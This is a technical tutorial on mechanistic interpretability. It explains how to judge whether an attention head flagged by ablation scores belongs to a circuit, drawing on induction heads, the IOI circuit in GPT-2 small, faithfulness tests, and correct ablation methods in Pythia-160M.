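# Judging whether an attention head flagged by ablation scores belongs to a circuit

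## Attention heads, circuits and ablation scores

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal components produce its behavior. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and much of it concerns attention heads, the units in a transformer that move information from one position in a text to another. A common first test of a head is ablation, in which the experimenter replaces the head's output with an uninformative value, runs the rest of the model as usual, and measures how much worse the model does on some task. The average fall in performance is the head's ablation score.

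Ablation takes so little compute that people usually score every head in a model and rank them. The top-ranked heads tend to include both heads that earlier studies have described and heads that no study has named. A high score for an unnamed head is hard to interpret because a model can do worse without a head for many reasons, and only some of them imply that the head is part of the circuit, the mechanism that carries out the task.

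### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. To compute these probabilities, it keeps one long vector per position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. This vector starts as the embedding of the token at that position, which is the vector the model has learned for that token. Each layer then adds to it through several attention heads and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately.

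The important word is "adds". No layer replaces the stream. At any depth it is the plain sum of the embedding and everything that earlier components have written:

$$x_i = \text{embedding}_i + \sum_{c\ \text{earlier}} \text{write}_c(i)$$

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses this equation to break the input of any component into contributions from identifiable earlier components. In GPT-2 the sum also has a term for the token's position, which the Pythia models lack. The vector has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small, but each head works with only 64 at a time, so two heads can easily write to parts of the stream that do not overlap. What a head writes stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it. A head in layer 3 can therefore directly affect one in layer 8.

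After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into one number for each vocabulary token, called the token's logit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

### What a head reads and writes

A head's work divides into two parts, and it pays to keep them apart from the start.

The query-key part determines where the information comes from. At each position, the head computes a query vector and a key vector from the residual stream. It then takes the dot product of the query with the key at that position and at every earlier one, and a softmax turns the results into positive attention weights that sum to one. If the weight on some earlier token is 0.9, the head "attends" to that token.

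The output-value part settles what information moves. From the stream at each source position the head computes a value vector. It averages the value vectors using the attention weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds the product to the stream at the destination:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues stress that $A$ and $W_O W_V$ are separable operations, since $A$ only mixes positions and $W_O W_V$ only transforms the vector at each position. An attention plot shows only $A$, and a head can attend to exactly the expected token yet write nothing that helps with the task.

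### Why one head can go and the rest stay

Standard code does not compute heads in this tidy way. It stacks the results of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix, so it looks as if the heads were inseparable. They are not. Cut the large matrix into one block per head, and the product becomes a sum with one term per head. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) turns this into a switch:

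$$a = \sum_i \xi_i\, h_i\, W_{O,i}$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention layer, $h_i$ is the result of head $i$ before its block of the output matrix, and $\xi_i$ is normally 1. Setting one $\xi_i$ to 0 deletes that head's term and leaves its neighbours in the layer as they were. The model's weights do not change.

The deletion has to happen before the large matrix mixes the heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes existing ablation code that instead zeroed a head-sized slice of the layer's finished output. Each number in that output can contain something from every head, so the code removed a little of every head's contribution without fully removing any one head's.

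Even with correct code, the heads are only partly separate, because their writes add up but later components process the sum nonlinearly. Each layer rescales the stream before reading it, by a factor that depends on the whole stream, and the softmax and the MLPs are also nonlinear. Removing one head subtracts exactly one term at that layer, but everything downstream then recomputes on a slightly different stream. The ablation score measures the final result, so it includes both the head's direct contribution to the output and its contribution through later heads and MLPs.

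### The ablation score

Take a set of $N$ prompts, each with a known correct next token. For each prompt, record the log-probability that the intact model gives to the correct token, then the log-probability that the model gives with the head ablated. The score is the average of the first minus the second:

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\ln p_n^{\text{intact}} - \ln p_n^{\text{ablated}}\right]$$

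Suppose the intact model gives the correct token a probability of 0.50 on one prompt, and ablating the head lowers this to 0.40. The prompt then contributes ln(0.50/0.40) ≈ 0.22 nats to the head's score. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Since language models train on the negative log-probability of the correct token (the loss), a score of 0.22 nats also means that ablating the head raises the loss on the task by 0.22.

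The score depends on the ratio of the probabilities before and after ablation. A fall from 0.05 to 0.04 gives the same 0.22 nats as a fall from 0.50 to 0.40, although the first is one percentage point and the second is ten. The score is also an average over prompts, so it can hide very different patterns. A head whose removal costs 0.22 nats on every prompt has nearly the same score as a head whose removal has no effect on nine prompts out of ten and cuts the probability from 0.50 to 0.05 on the tenth (ln 10 = 2.30, and a tenth of that is 0.23). These cases are very different evidence about what a head does, so it helps to check the scores prompt by prompt before trusting the mean.

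*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports the loss increase from zeroing each of the 16 heads in a small transformer, at points before, during and after a transition in its training. Before the transition, zeroing any one head raised the loss by at most 0.02 nats, which is a fall of about 2% in the probability of the correct token. During the transition, zeroing head L0H3 (head 3 of layer 0, both counted from 0) raised the loss by 1.41 nats in one version of the task, roughly a fourfold fall in that probability. Afterwards, zeroing any one head in layer 0 raised the loss by 3.1 to 3.7 nats, a 22- to 40-fold fall. The paper attributes these last figures to the layer's role in reading the input tokens. This is a reason for caution about high scores, since a head that the model needs to read its input will score highly on almost any task.

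A negative score means that the model did better without the head. If removing the head raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.50 to 0.55, the prompt contributes −0.10 to the score. Small negative scores are often noise, but a large and consistent one shows that the head has a definite role, which is to make the correct answer less likely.

Scoring every head in a model takes one run over the prompts per head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 for the 144 heads of BERT, an earlier language model, and found that most contributed very little. Experimenters may replace a removed head's output with zeros, its average output, or its output on another prompt, and this choice can change the scores substantially.

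### Circuits, and the induction circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The paper tests a proposed circuit by knocking out everything outside it and checking whether what remains still does the task. A circuit is therefore specific to a given model and task. Saying that a head belongs to a circuit means that it passes something the task needs to other parts of the circuit or to the output.

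The best-known example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A model with this circuit is more likely to predict "sat" as the next word. Two heads in different layers produce the effect.

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, attends from each token to the one just before it. At "sat" it attends to "cat" and writes into the stream at "sat" a trace of what came before, in effect "the token before this one was *cat*".
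2. An induction head, in a later layer, is at work on the second "cat". Its query matches keys that carry the trace "preceded by *cat*". The key at "sat" carries it, so the head attends to "sat", copies that token's identity to the current position, and raises the logit of "sat".

The induction head can make its match only because an earlier head put information about the preceding token into its keys. A model with a single attention layer therefore cannot form the circuit. Elhage and colleagues worked this out in two-layer models without MLPs, where they could read the connection off the weights. They also describe a variant in which the earlier head attends a little further back than one token, which allows matches on longer stretches of text.

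For larger models, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour alone. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens are random so that knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The definition does not mention the previous-token head, so a head can qualify as an induction head without anyone having shown where its input comes from.

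Wang measures copying with the same kind of sequence. Each prompt is a start marker, 128 random tokens, then an exact repeat of those 128. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the repeat, and it is large when the model copies well.

### Indirect object identification

The other standard task, indirect object identification (IOI), uses ordinary English sentences. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues chose this task because the right answer follows from a simple three-step rule: find the names in the sentence, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Their circuit has 26 heads, and the main classes of heads correspond to these steps.

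- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first one and write a signal that the name has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) act at the end of the prompt. They read that signal and change the queries of the next group so that it attends less to "John".
- Name-mover heads also act at the end. They attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output. The three of them are L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, and on average they put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name.

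This circuit also contains the induction circuit. Previous-token heads mark the word after the first "John", and induction heads at the second "John" attend to that marked word, which gives the model another way to detect the repetition. Induction heads are therefore used in a task that does not involve continuing a sequence, so a head's type is not enough to determine which circuits it belongs to.

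IOI also has the clearest example of heads that work against the answer. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence with other names. The margin between "Mary" and "John" shrank when they did this to the name movers, but grew for two heads, L10H7 and L11H10. These negative name movers attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. They included both heads in the 26-head circuit, so a rule that admits only heads with positive scores would leave out part of it. A head with a score near zero can also belong, because the circuit contains backup heads that matter mainly once the regular name movers are removed.

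That study measured the difference between the logits of the two names, averaged over prompts. For GPT-2 small, the mean difference is 3.56. The model gives the correct name a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, but the correct name's average probability is only 49%. Much of the remaining probability goes to words that are neither name. A fall in the log-probability of "Mary" could therefore come from a shift towards "John", which is relevant to the task, or towards "the", which mostly is not. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses IOI as a test case and reports 79.7% accuracy for the model, presumably under a stricter standard than ranking the correct name above the other name.

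### A layer 3 head in Pythia-160M

*Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of language models of different sizes that share one architecture and were trained on data in the same order. The models are popular for work of this kind because researchers can download them along with snapshots from training. Pythia-160M, one of the smaller models, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. GPT-2 small has the same layout but differs in two ways that matter here.

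GPT-2 and Pythia differ in the order of computation within a layer. In GPT-2, the attention heads write to the residual stream, and the MLP of the same layer then reads the result. Wang notes that in Pythia the heads and MLP run in parallel from the same input, so a head cannot feed the MLP of its own layer. For example, the earliest components in Pythia that can read the output of a layer 3 head are the heads and MLP of layer 4.

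GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in how they handle position. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the stream at the start, while Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which bring position in only when a head compares queries with keys. Elhage and colleagues mention an alternative way of building an induction head that relies on position vectors in the stream, and they say that rotary models do not have it. In Pythia-160M, an induction head's keys therefore likely come from an earlier head that passes along the preceding token. That head is not quite certain to be the only source, since Wang finds that a rotary model's stream still comes to carry some information about position.

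To list the induction heads, Wang ran the repeated random blocks through the model and ranked all heads by how strongly each attends from a token in the repeat to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. The top five in Pythia-160M are L4H6, L4H10, L5H0, L5H6 and L8H2. This ranking tests prefix matching but not copying. The cut-off at five is a convention, used both for models with 144 heads and for models with over a thousand, so the sixth head may score nearly as high as the fifth.

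The two models differ greatly in how well they copy before any ablation. On the repeated block, GPT-2 small has an average loss of 0.21 nats, or a typical probability of 0.81 for the correct token. Pythia-160M has an average loss of 7.33 nats, or a typical probability below 0.001. Repetition still helps Pythia-160M a great deal, since its loss on the first block is 24.55 nats, but it is far from reliable on random tokens. Scores in nats from the two models on this material are therefore not comparable. The fall from 0.50 to 0.40 above only illustrates the arithmetic and does not show how this model behaves on random text.

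Suppose someone ablates all 144 heads of Pythia-160M on a copying task, and a layer 3 head that no study has named ranks near the top. Its position is suggestive because layer 3 comes before all five of the listed induction heads, so the head could feed any of them and none of them could feed it. It could feed L4H6 and L4H10 only directly, because no component sits between a layer 3 head's output and a layer 4 head's input. It could feed L5H0, L5H6 and L8H2 either directly or through other heads and MLPs. A previous-token head would fit this position well.

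But "could feed" follows from the layer number alone, and is equally true of the other 11 heads in layer 3 and the 36 heads in layers 0 to 2. The high score has several other possible explanations. The head might be an induction head itself, ranked sixth or lower on Wang's list. It might do general work that every task depends on, like the layer 0 heads in the small transformer above. Removing it might put the stream in a state that later layers never received in training, in which case the damage would be weak evidence of what the head normally contributes. Or it might rank first by chance, since one of the 144 heads must have the highest score on any set of prompts.

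Inferring from a low ablation score that a head is outside a circuit is no safer than inferring from a high score that it belongs. In GPT-2 small, L4H11 is a previous-token head, and Wang's analysis of the weights found that its output connects more strongly than any other head's to the keys of all five induction heads listed for that model. Ablating it alone removes only 1.9% of the induction gain. A plausible circuit member can therefore score low, so ablation scores cannot be used to rank heads by membership.

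Showing that the layer 3 head is part of a circuit takes more evidence than a drop in performance when it is removed. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* points to two practices in recent circuit work: comparing results with matched baselines and testing on held-out data (prompts not used to pick the head). These address luck and general damage to the model as explanations for the drop. By the definition of a circuit, the evidence must also establish what the head reads, what it writes, and which later component uses that output.

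## What a head must have shown to count as established

The obvious standard for judging the flagged head in layer 3 of Pythia-160M is the evidence for heads that researchers already accept. A head is established when several kinds of published evidence support its role in a circuit for a stated model and task. Induction heads and the IOI heads of GPT-2 small are the usual examples. The evidence for them is good but uneven, and later work has weakened some of it.

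### The ladder of claims

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* ranks claims about a head on a ladder with five rungs, from weakest to strongest. In ordinary usage they come to this:

1. Correlation. Something about the head goes along with the task. For example, Wang and colleagues found that the more a name mover attends to a name, the more strongly it writes towards that name's logit (a correlation above 0.81). Nobody has changed anything in the model yet, so the head may be a bystander.
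2. Decodability. A simple classifier, called a probe, can recover task-relevant information from the head's output. Later layers may still ignore that information.
3. Intervention effect. Changing the head changes performance, by more than changing matched controls does, and on held-out data.
4. Specific causal contribution. Removing the head hurts this task more than it hurts unrelated ones. A head that the model needs to read any input at all would fail here.
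5. Mechanistic role. The evidence identifies what the head computes. The paper suggests activation patching (copying a head's output from one prompt into a run on another), studying how the effect depends on the input, and changing particular directions in the head's output.

An ablation score is evidence for an intervention effect but not for any higher level. The paper's five heads in GPT-2 small reached only that level, because removing them did not reliably hurt copying more than it hurt arithmetic.

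The ladder ranks claims by strength, but the evidence need not be gathered in that order. A flagged head usually has evidence of an intervention effect but none of correlation or decodability, which are both easy to check. To count as established, it needs evidence of a mechanistic role, and the weaker kinds of evidence should be consistent with that role.

### How induction heads became established

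The behavioural definition of an induction head involves no intervention, so meeting it does not show that the head matters to the model. Olsson and colleagues draw on training history, a change of architecture, and ablations for evidence that such heads matter.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" follows 34 transformers through training and measures in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. A larger difference means the model gains more from having read more of the text. The difference stays below 0.15 nats early in training, jumps to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stays flat. Induction heads form in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot form the induction circuit, never develop much in-context learning.

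Things that appear together may share a cause. Olsson and colleagues point out that this could be the moment when a model learns to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once. To get beyond timing, they changed the architecture so that a head no longer needs an earlier head to tell it which token came before. In these "smeared key" models, each head's key at position $j$ is a blend of two neighbouring keys:

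$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns the number $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ maps it into the range from 0 to 1. With this change, one-layer models do develop in-context learning, and deeper models develop it earlier. The result fits the induction account well but does not rule out that large models also use other mechanisms.

The ablations are the strongest evidence. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning appears to come from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, the ablations show that these heads contribute, but Olsson and colleagues consider the results only suggestive about whether the heads account for most of the in-context learning. They ran no ablations on their full-scale models, so the evidence there is mainly correlational. Pythia-160M has MLPs, so the best-supported finding, which is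 for small models without MLPs, does not cover it.

Induction heads are also defined by their behavior on random tokens, so the label doesn't establish what a head does on ordinary text. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that matched prefixes well on random tokens (a score of 0.85) but copied weakly (0.20). When real text repeated a sentence in English, French and German, the head attended to the word that should come next in translation.

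The list of five induction heads for Pythia-160M, which rests on prefix matching alone, supports only a claim of correlation.

### The IOI circuit and its three tests

Wang and colleagues built the IOI circuit backwards from the output. Using path patching, which changes what one head sends to a chosen later component, they first found the heads that write directly to the logits. They then looked for the heads that affect those heads' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10). After that, they looked for the heads that feed into the S-inhibition heads.

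"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested what the heads do at each stage. For the name movers, it passed the residual stream at a name through the head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only there, and checked whether the name was among the five highest logits. This happened more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Together with the path patching, this is evidence of a mechanistic role.

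Some of the 26 heads have weaker support. For the duplicate-token heads and induction heads, Wang and colleagues list checks on the weights that they skipped for lack of time. The induction heads also have an unfamiliar role in this circuit. They and the duplicate-token heads seem to pass on the position of the first "John". Patching in their output from sentences with an altered position signal caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that came from patching the S-inhibition heads. The figure was less than 8% when the sentences instead had a different repeated name in the same position. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads pass on the position.

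They then tested the circuit as a whole. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference between the correct name and the subject when they mean-ablate everything outside the circuit $C$. Let $M$ be the whole model, and let $C \setminus K$ be the circuit with a set of heads $K$ also knocked out.

Faithfulness means that the circuit alone performs about as well as the model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| \ \text{is small}$$

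The circuit's score differed from the full model's by 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance. But faithfulness, which measures this difference, is poor at revealing missing heads. A simpler version of the circuit differed from the full model by only 0.1, even though it left out the backup and negative name movers.

Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. The circuit and the model must stay alike when both lose the same heads:

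$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \ \text{is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

If a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough for the task, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful. But removing that mechanism from both the circuit and the model makes the circuit fail, while the model still works because it has the other. A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues removed random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets that a greedy search chose to maximize the difference between the circuit's score and the model's. The random subsets and whole classes gave small differences. The greedy search found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's full score on the task. The IOI circuit may therefore be missing some heads.

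Minimality asks whether every head $v$ in the circuit is needed. For each one, there must be some set $K$ of other circuit heads whose removal makes $v$ matter:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \ \text{is large for some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$$

The test uses the set $K$ because a backup head has little effect until the heads it backs up are removed. Every head in the circuit passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, or about 0.04. That is a low bar, especially when the experimenter can choose $K$ to maximize the head's effect. A fair test of a flagged head would compare it with random heads, choosing $K$ for each of them in the same way.

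Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would fail. Since the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, a second "Mary" should disrupt it. When they added a sentence mentioning Mary again, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, but the prediction still had a real chance of being wrong.

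### Faithfulness changes with the ablation

The 87% figure comes from one way of running the faithfulness test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the ablation methods of seven circuit studies and found that no two matched. They then reran the test on the IOI circuit using different ablation methods.

Wang and colleagues described connections between heads, but for this test they ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit at the token positions it specifies, the median result rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the correct name more than the full model did. This is troubling because that version of the test most closely matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it. Replacing outputs with those from another prompt instead of an average lowered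 the scores, though the change was statistically clear only when whole heads were ablated. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores.

The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.3. Averaging the logit differences first gives 3.3/4.1, or 80%. Taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 300%)/2, or 188%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found much higher scores when the percentages were taken first, and some single prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but differs greatly from it on many individual prompts.

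Miller and colleagues argue that there is no single true circuit, because different ablation methods can each identify the correct circuit for a slightly different task. Their example is a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because a program compiled it directly into the weights. The model calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection. Swapping in the value from another input preserves the information, so the circuit can leave the connection out. In IOI, the corresponding choice is whether the task includes working out that a name should come next, or only which name.

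Two careful experimenters can disagree about whether a flagged head belongs to the circuit, without either having made a mistake, because they used different kinds of ablation. For example, a head that helps the model predict that some name comes next could count as part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under mean ablation.

### Formal tests of published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the idea of a circuit into three strict statistical tests.

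- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be as likely to outscore the model as the model is to outscore the circuit. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's, then $|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}|$ must be below a small tolerance.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relation to the scores of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that the experimenters added at random.

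Of the six circuits, the two compiled ones passed all three tests. Among the four from trained models, the induction circuit passed the tests for independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The IOI circuit failed all three, as did a circuit for predicting a later year in phrases like "from 1973 to 19".

These failures need careful interpretation because a circuit passes when the test finds no clear departure from the ideal. With enough data, a circuit will fail for a small flaw, and with too little, a bad circuit can pass. The minimality test also differs from that of Wang and colleagues, since it removes each connection while the rest of the circuit is intact. Backup heads look unnecessary under those conditions, which may explain part of the IOI result. Shi and colleagues say that the discovered circuits are far from random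 parts of the model. For two of them, however, removing 20% of the connections made little difference, so a connection's inclusion in a published circuit is weak evidence that it matters.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit may pass a faithfulness test that other circuits pass equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour with zero error, and more than one valid interpretation of what a single circuit computes. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) notes that this work used small networks and toy tasks, where researchers could list every candidate explanation. It also cites work by Chen and colleagues that found structurally different circuits, all sparse and faithful, for the same task. In its own experiments, zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for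 the same neurons.

How far the problem extends to language models is uncertain, because nobody can list every candidate circuit in GPT-2 small. Requiring completeness also removes some of the ambiguity. If the model uses two mechanisms in parallel, a complete circuit must include both, so there is no need to choose between them. But the IOI circuit did badly on the hardest completeness test. A flagged head's absence from a published circuit, or its presence in some faithful circuit, is therefore little evidence of whether it belongs.

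### A recent case: sixteen heads in a jet classifier

In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) applied nearly the whole sequence of tests to a small transformer. The model classifies jets (sprays of particles from collisions) by whether a top quark produced them. It processes the particles with four layers of four heads, so a complete search is far easier than in Pythia-160M.

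They trained the model five times with different random seeds, zero-ablated all 16 heads in each run, and measured how much the logit difference between "top quark" and "background" fell. L0H1 and L1H3 had the largest average falls, 1.49 and 1.47, and the same six heads ranked highest in every run. They take this stability as evidence that the circuit reflects the task rather than one lucky run. However, the agreement is surprisingly close, because head numbers within a layer are arbitrary and networks that start from unrelated random weights have no obvious reason to put the same function in head 1 each time. The runs may not have been fully independent.

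Keeping the six heads and ablating the other ten gave an AUC of 0.953, against 0.979 for the full model. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random top-quark jet above a random background jet. Rai and Ganguly report this as 97.3% of full performance, but guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Measured from that baseline, the circuit keeps about 94%, and L0H1 alone keeps 77% instead of the reported 89%. A probe on the particle embeddings, before any attention head has acted, reached an AUC of 0.918, so being able to decode the answer is little evidence of what the heads contribute.

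Rai and Ganguly's most useful test compares their circuit with chance. They drew 200 random sets of six heads, and 8 of them did as well as the chosen circuit or better. This puts the circuit at a respectable 96th percentile, but if the same share holds across all 8,008 possible sets of six, about 320 would do at least as well. Rai and Ganguly acknowledge that they did not test minimality in the strict sense. They added the six heads one at a time and watched the AUC rise.

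The evidence for the heads' roles is weaker. Rai and Ganguly ran path patching on only one of the five trained models. They scrambled jets by swapping in particles from other jets, then restored one head's original output and measured how much of the original logit difference came back:

$$\text{direct effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

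The average logit difference was 0.021 on the original jets and 0.089 on the scrambled ones, so the denominator is −0.068. Scrambling had not lowered the model's average confidence in "top quark", and dividing by so small a number inflates the normalized effects. L0H1's direct effect of 4.25, the basis for labeling it the "primary source", corresponds to a shift of about −0.29, which takes the logit difference well past its original value. The signs of the effects stayed the same under a second way of scrambling, but signs alone are weak evidence for dividing the heads into sources, relays and a readout.

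Rai and Ganguly also removed heads in pairs. Their published sums imply that removing L0H1 alone has an effect of 1.51 and removing L0H2 alone has an effect of 0.73. The reported effect of removing both is 0.73, the same as removing L0H2 alone. For each of the three pairs within layer 1, the joint effect also matches that of one of the two heads, to within rounding. Rai and Ganguly interpret this as redundancy, but a simpler explanation is that the code removed only one head whenever both were in the same layer.

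L0H1 has shown a large intervention effect, which recurred in five runs. A specific causal contribution is hard even to define for a model that does only one task, and the head's mechanistic role is still a hypothesis.

### Rescoring old and new heads together

A head is therefore established only for a particular model, task, set of prompts and method, and the result may not hold if any of these changes. When Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family, they again found a few heads writing directly to the logits, but not all of these attended to the two names. A head's role in GPT-2 small is not evidence of what the head with the same number does in Pythia-160M, and a published score from one ablation method is not a benchmark for a score from another.

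The remedy is to score the established heads again alongside the flagged one. For the layer 3 head in Pythia-160M, that means testing the five listed induction heads with the same prompts, ablation, task measure and controls. If the listed heads stand out and the layer 3 head scores in their range, the comparison is informative. If the listed heads score near zero, the protocol may fail to detect heads of that kind, or the ranking by attention may have selected heads that this model hardly uses for copying. In either case, their scores can't serve as a reference for the layer 3 head's high score.

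## Measuring the ablation score correctly

Scoring the layer 3 head and the five listed induction heads together helps only if the scores are sound. Four measurement choices can produce a false flag: where in the attention layer the experimenter ablates, what replaces the head, how the experimenter measures performance, and whether the score comes from an actual ablation or a gradient-based estimate.

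### Where to cut

An ablation has to remove the head's output before the output matrix mixes it with the outputs of the other heads in its layer. This is easy to get wrong because the vectors entering and leaving the matrix can be the same size. In GPT-2 small, both have 768 numbers (12 heads × 64 numbers each), so code that mistakenly removes a 64-number slice after the matrix still runs without an error message.

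Two heads with one number each are enough to show the difference. Let $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 3$ be their results, and let the output matrix combine them as

$$o_1 = z_1 + 2z_2 = 8, \qquad o_2 = 3z_1 - z_2 = 3$$

Head 1 contributes (2, 6) to this output. Setting $z_1$ to 0 removes that contribution and leaves (6, −3). Setting $o_1$ to 0 leaves (0, 3), which removes 2 units from head 1 and 6 from head 2 but keeps the 6 units that head 1 adds to the second coordinate.

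Experimenters usually ablate a head with a hook, a function that runs when data passes through a chosen part of the model and can alter that data. A hook on the output of the attention layer receives a vector in which the heads' outputs are already mixed. The right choice is a "pre-hook" on the output projection, the module that holds the output matrix, because it receives the data before the module mixes the heads' outputs.

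*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, by Juli Huang, measures how much this matters in GPT-2 small. Each prompt consists of four common words, a full stop, and the first three words again, so the correct next token is the fourth word. Huang used half of the 200 prompts to pick heads and the other half to test them. Huang scored all 144 heads once with each cut, by how much the log-probability of the fourth word fell.

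The two sets of scores were almost unrelated. Their correlation was 0.057 (0.110 when computed on ranks), and their top fives had no heads in common. The correlation is the stronger evidence, since the top fives of two unrelated rankings of 144 heads would have no overlap about 84% of the time. On average, a head's two scores differed by 0.067 nats, more than twice the average head's score of about 0.03. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and the top fives again had no overlap. Both models belong to the same family, but the mixing happens in any transformer whose heads share an output matrix.

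In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the output projection is called `c_proj` in GPT-2 and `dense` in Pythia, so Pythia's module for layer 3 is `gpt_neox.layers[3].attention.dense`. In Pythia-160M, the projection's input has 768 numbers at each position. Counting from 0, numbers $64h$ to $64h+63$ come from head $h$, so L3H5's slice is 320 to 383. The code behind *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) calculates the slice width by dividing the input size by the number of heads, which is safer than hardcoding 64 when the same script has to run on several models.

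Testing the ablation takes a few minutes. Huang's code checks that the hook zeroes the requested slice and changes nothing else in the projection's input, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly. The second check matters because a hook left in place distorts the score of every head tested after it.

Another easy test is to ablate one head and count how many of the 768 numbers in the layer's output change. Nearly all of them should change. If the ablation was mistakenly applied after the output matrix instead of before it, at most 64 will. The change should also equal, up to rounding, the negative of the head's 64 numbers multiplied by its block of the output matrix.

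Removing every head is a less useful test. It can catch code that skips a slice because, as *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* points out, all rankings must give the same result once no heads are left. But it can't catch code that slices the layer's finished output by mistake, because zeroing all 12 of those slices also removes the layer's whole contribution.

### What to put in the head's place

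A transformer has no setting that marks a head as absent, so every ablation has to replace the head's output with some value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage this can do. Deletion is the loss of what the head's output conveyed about the prompt, and spoofing is the harm from false or incoherent information that the replacement introduces.

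Suppose a model has to choose between two equally common answers and relies entirely on one head to do so. Without the head's information, the model can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5, and the resulting loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats reflects what the head contributed. If the replacement comes from a prompt with the other answer, the model will be confidently wrong, and its loss will exceed the head's contribution, with no upper limit.

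*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average $\mu$ over some dataset and the variation $\delta(x)$ that depends on the prompt $x$. This split makes it easier to compare the usual replacements for the head's output.

| Replacement | What it removes | Is the value normal for the head? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$ | Often not |
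| Mean | $\delta(x)$ only | Central, but perhaps a value that the head never produces |
| Resample | $\delta(x)$, with another prompt's variation in its place | Yes, but it may clash with the rest of the stream |
| Optimal | $\delta(x)$, with a trained constant in place of $\mu$ | Not necessarily |

Li and Janson note that a model's components are so closely related that the value of one can nearly be worked out from the others. Almost any replacement value, even one that is normal for the head, therefore creates a combination that did not occur in training. How much this matters depends on how badly the combination disrupts later layers.

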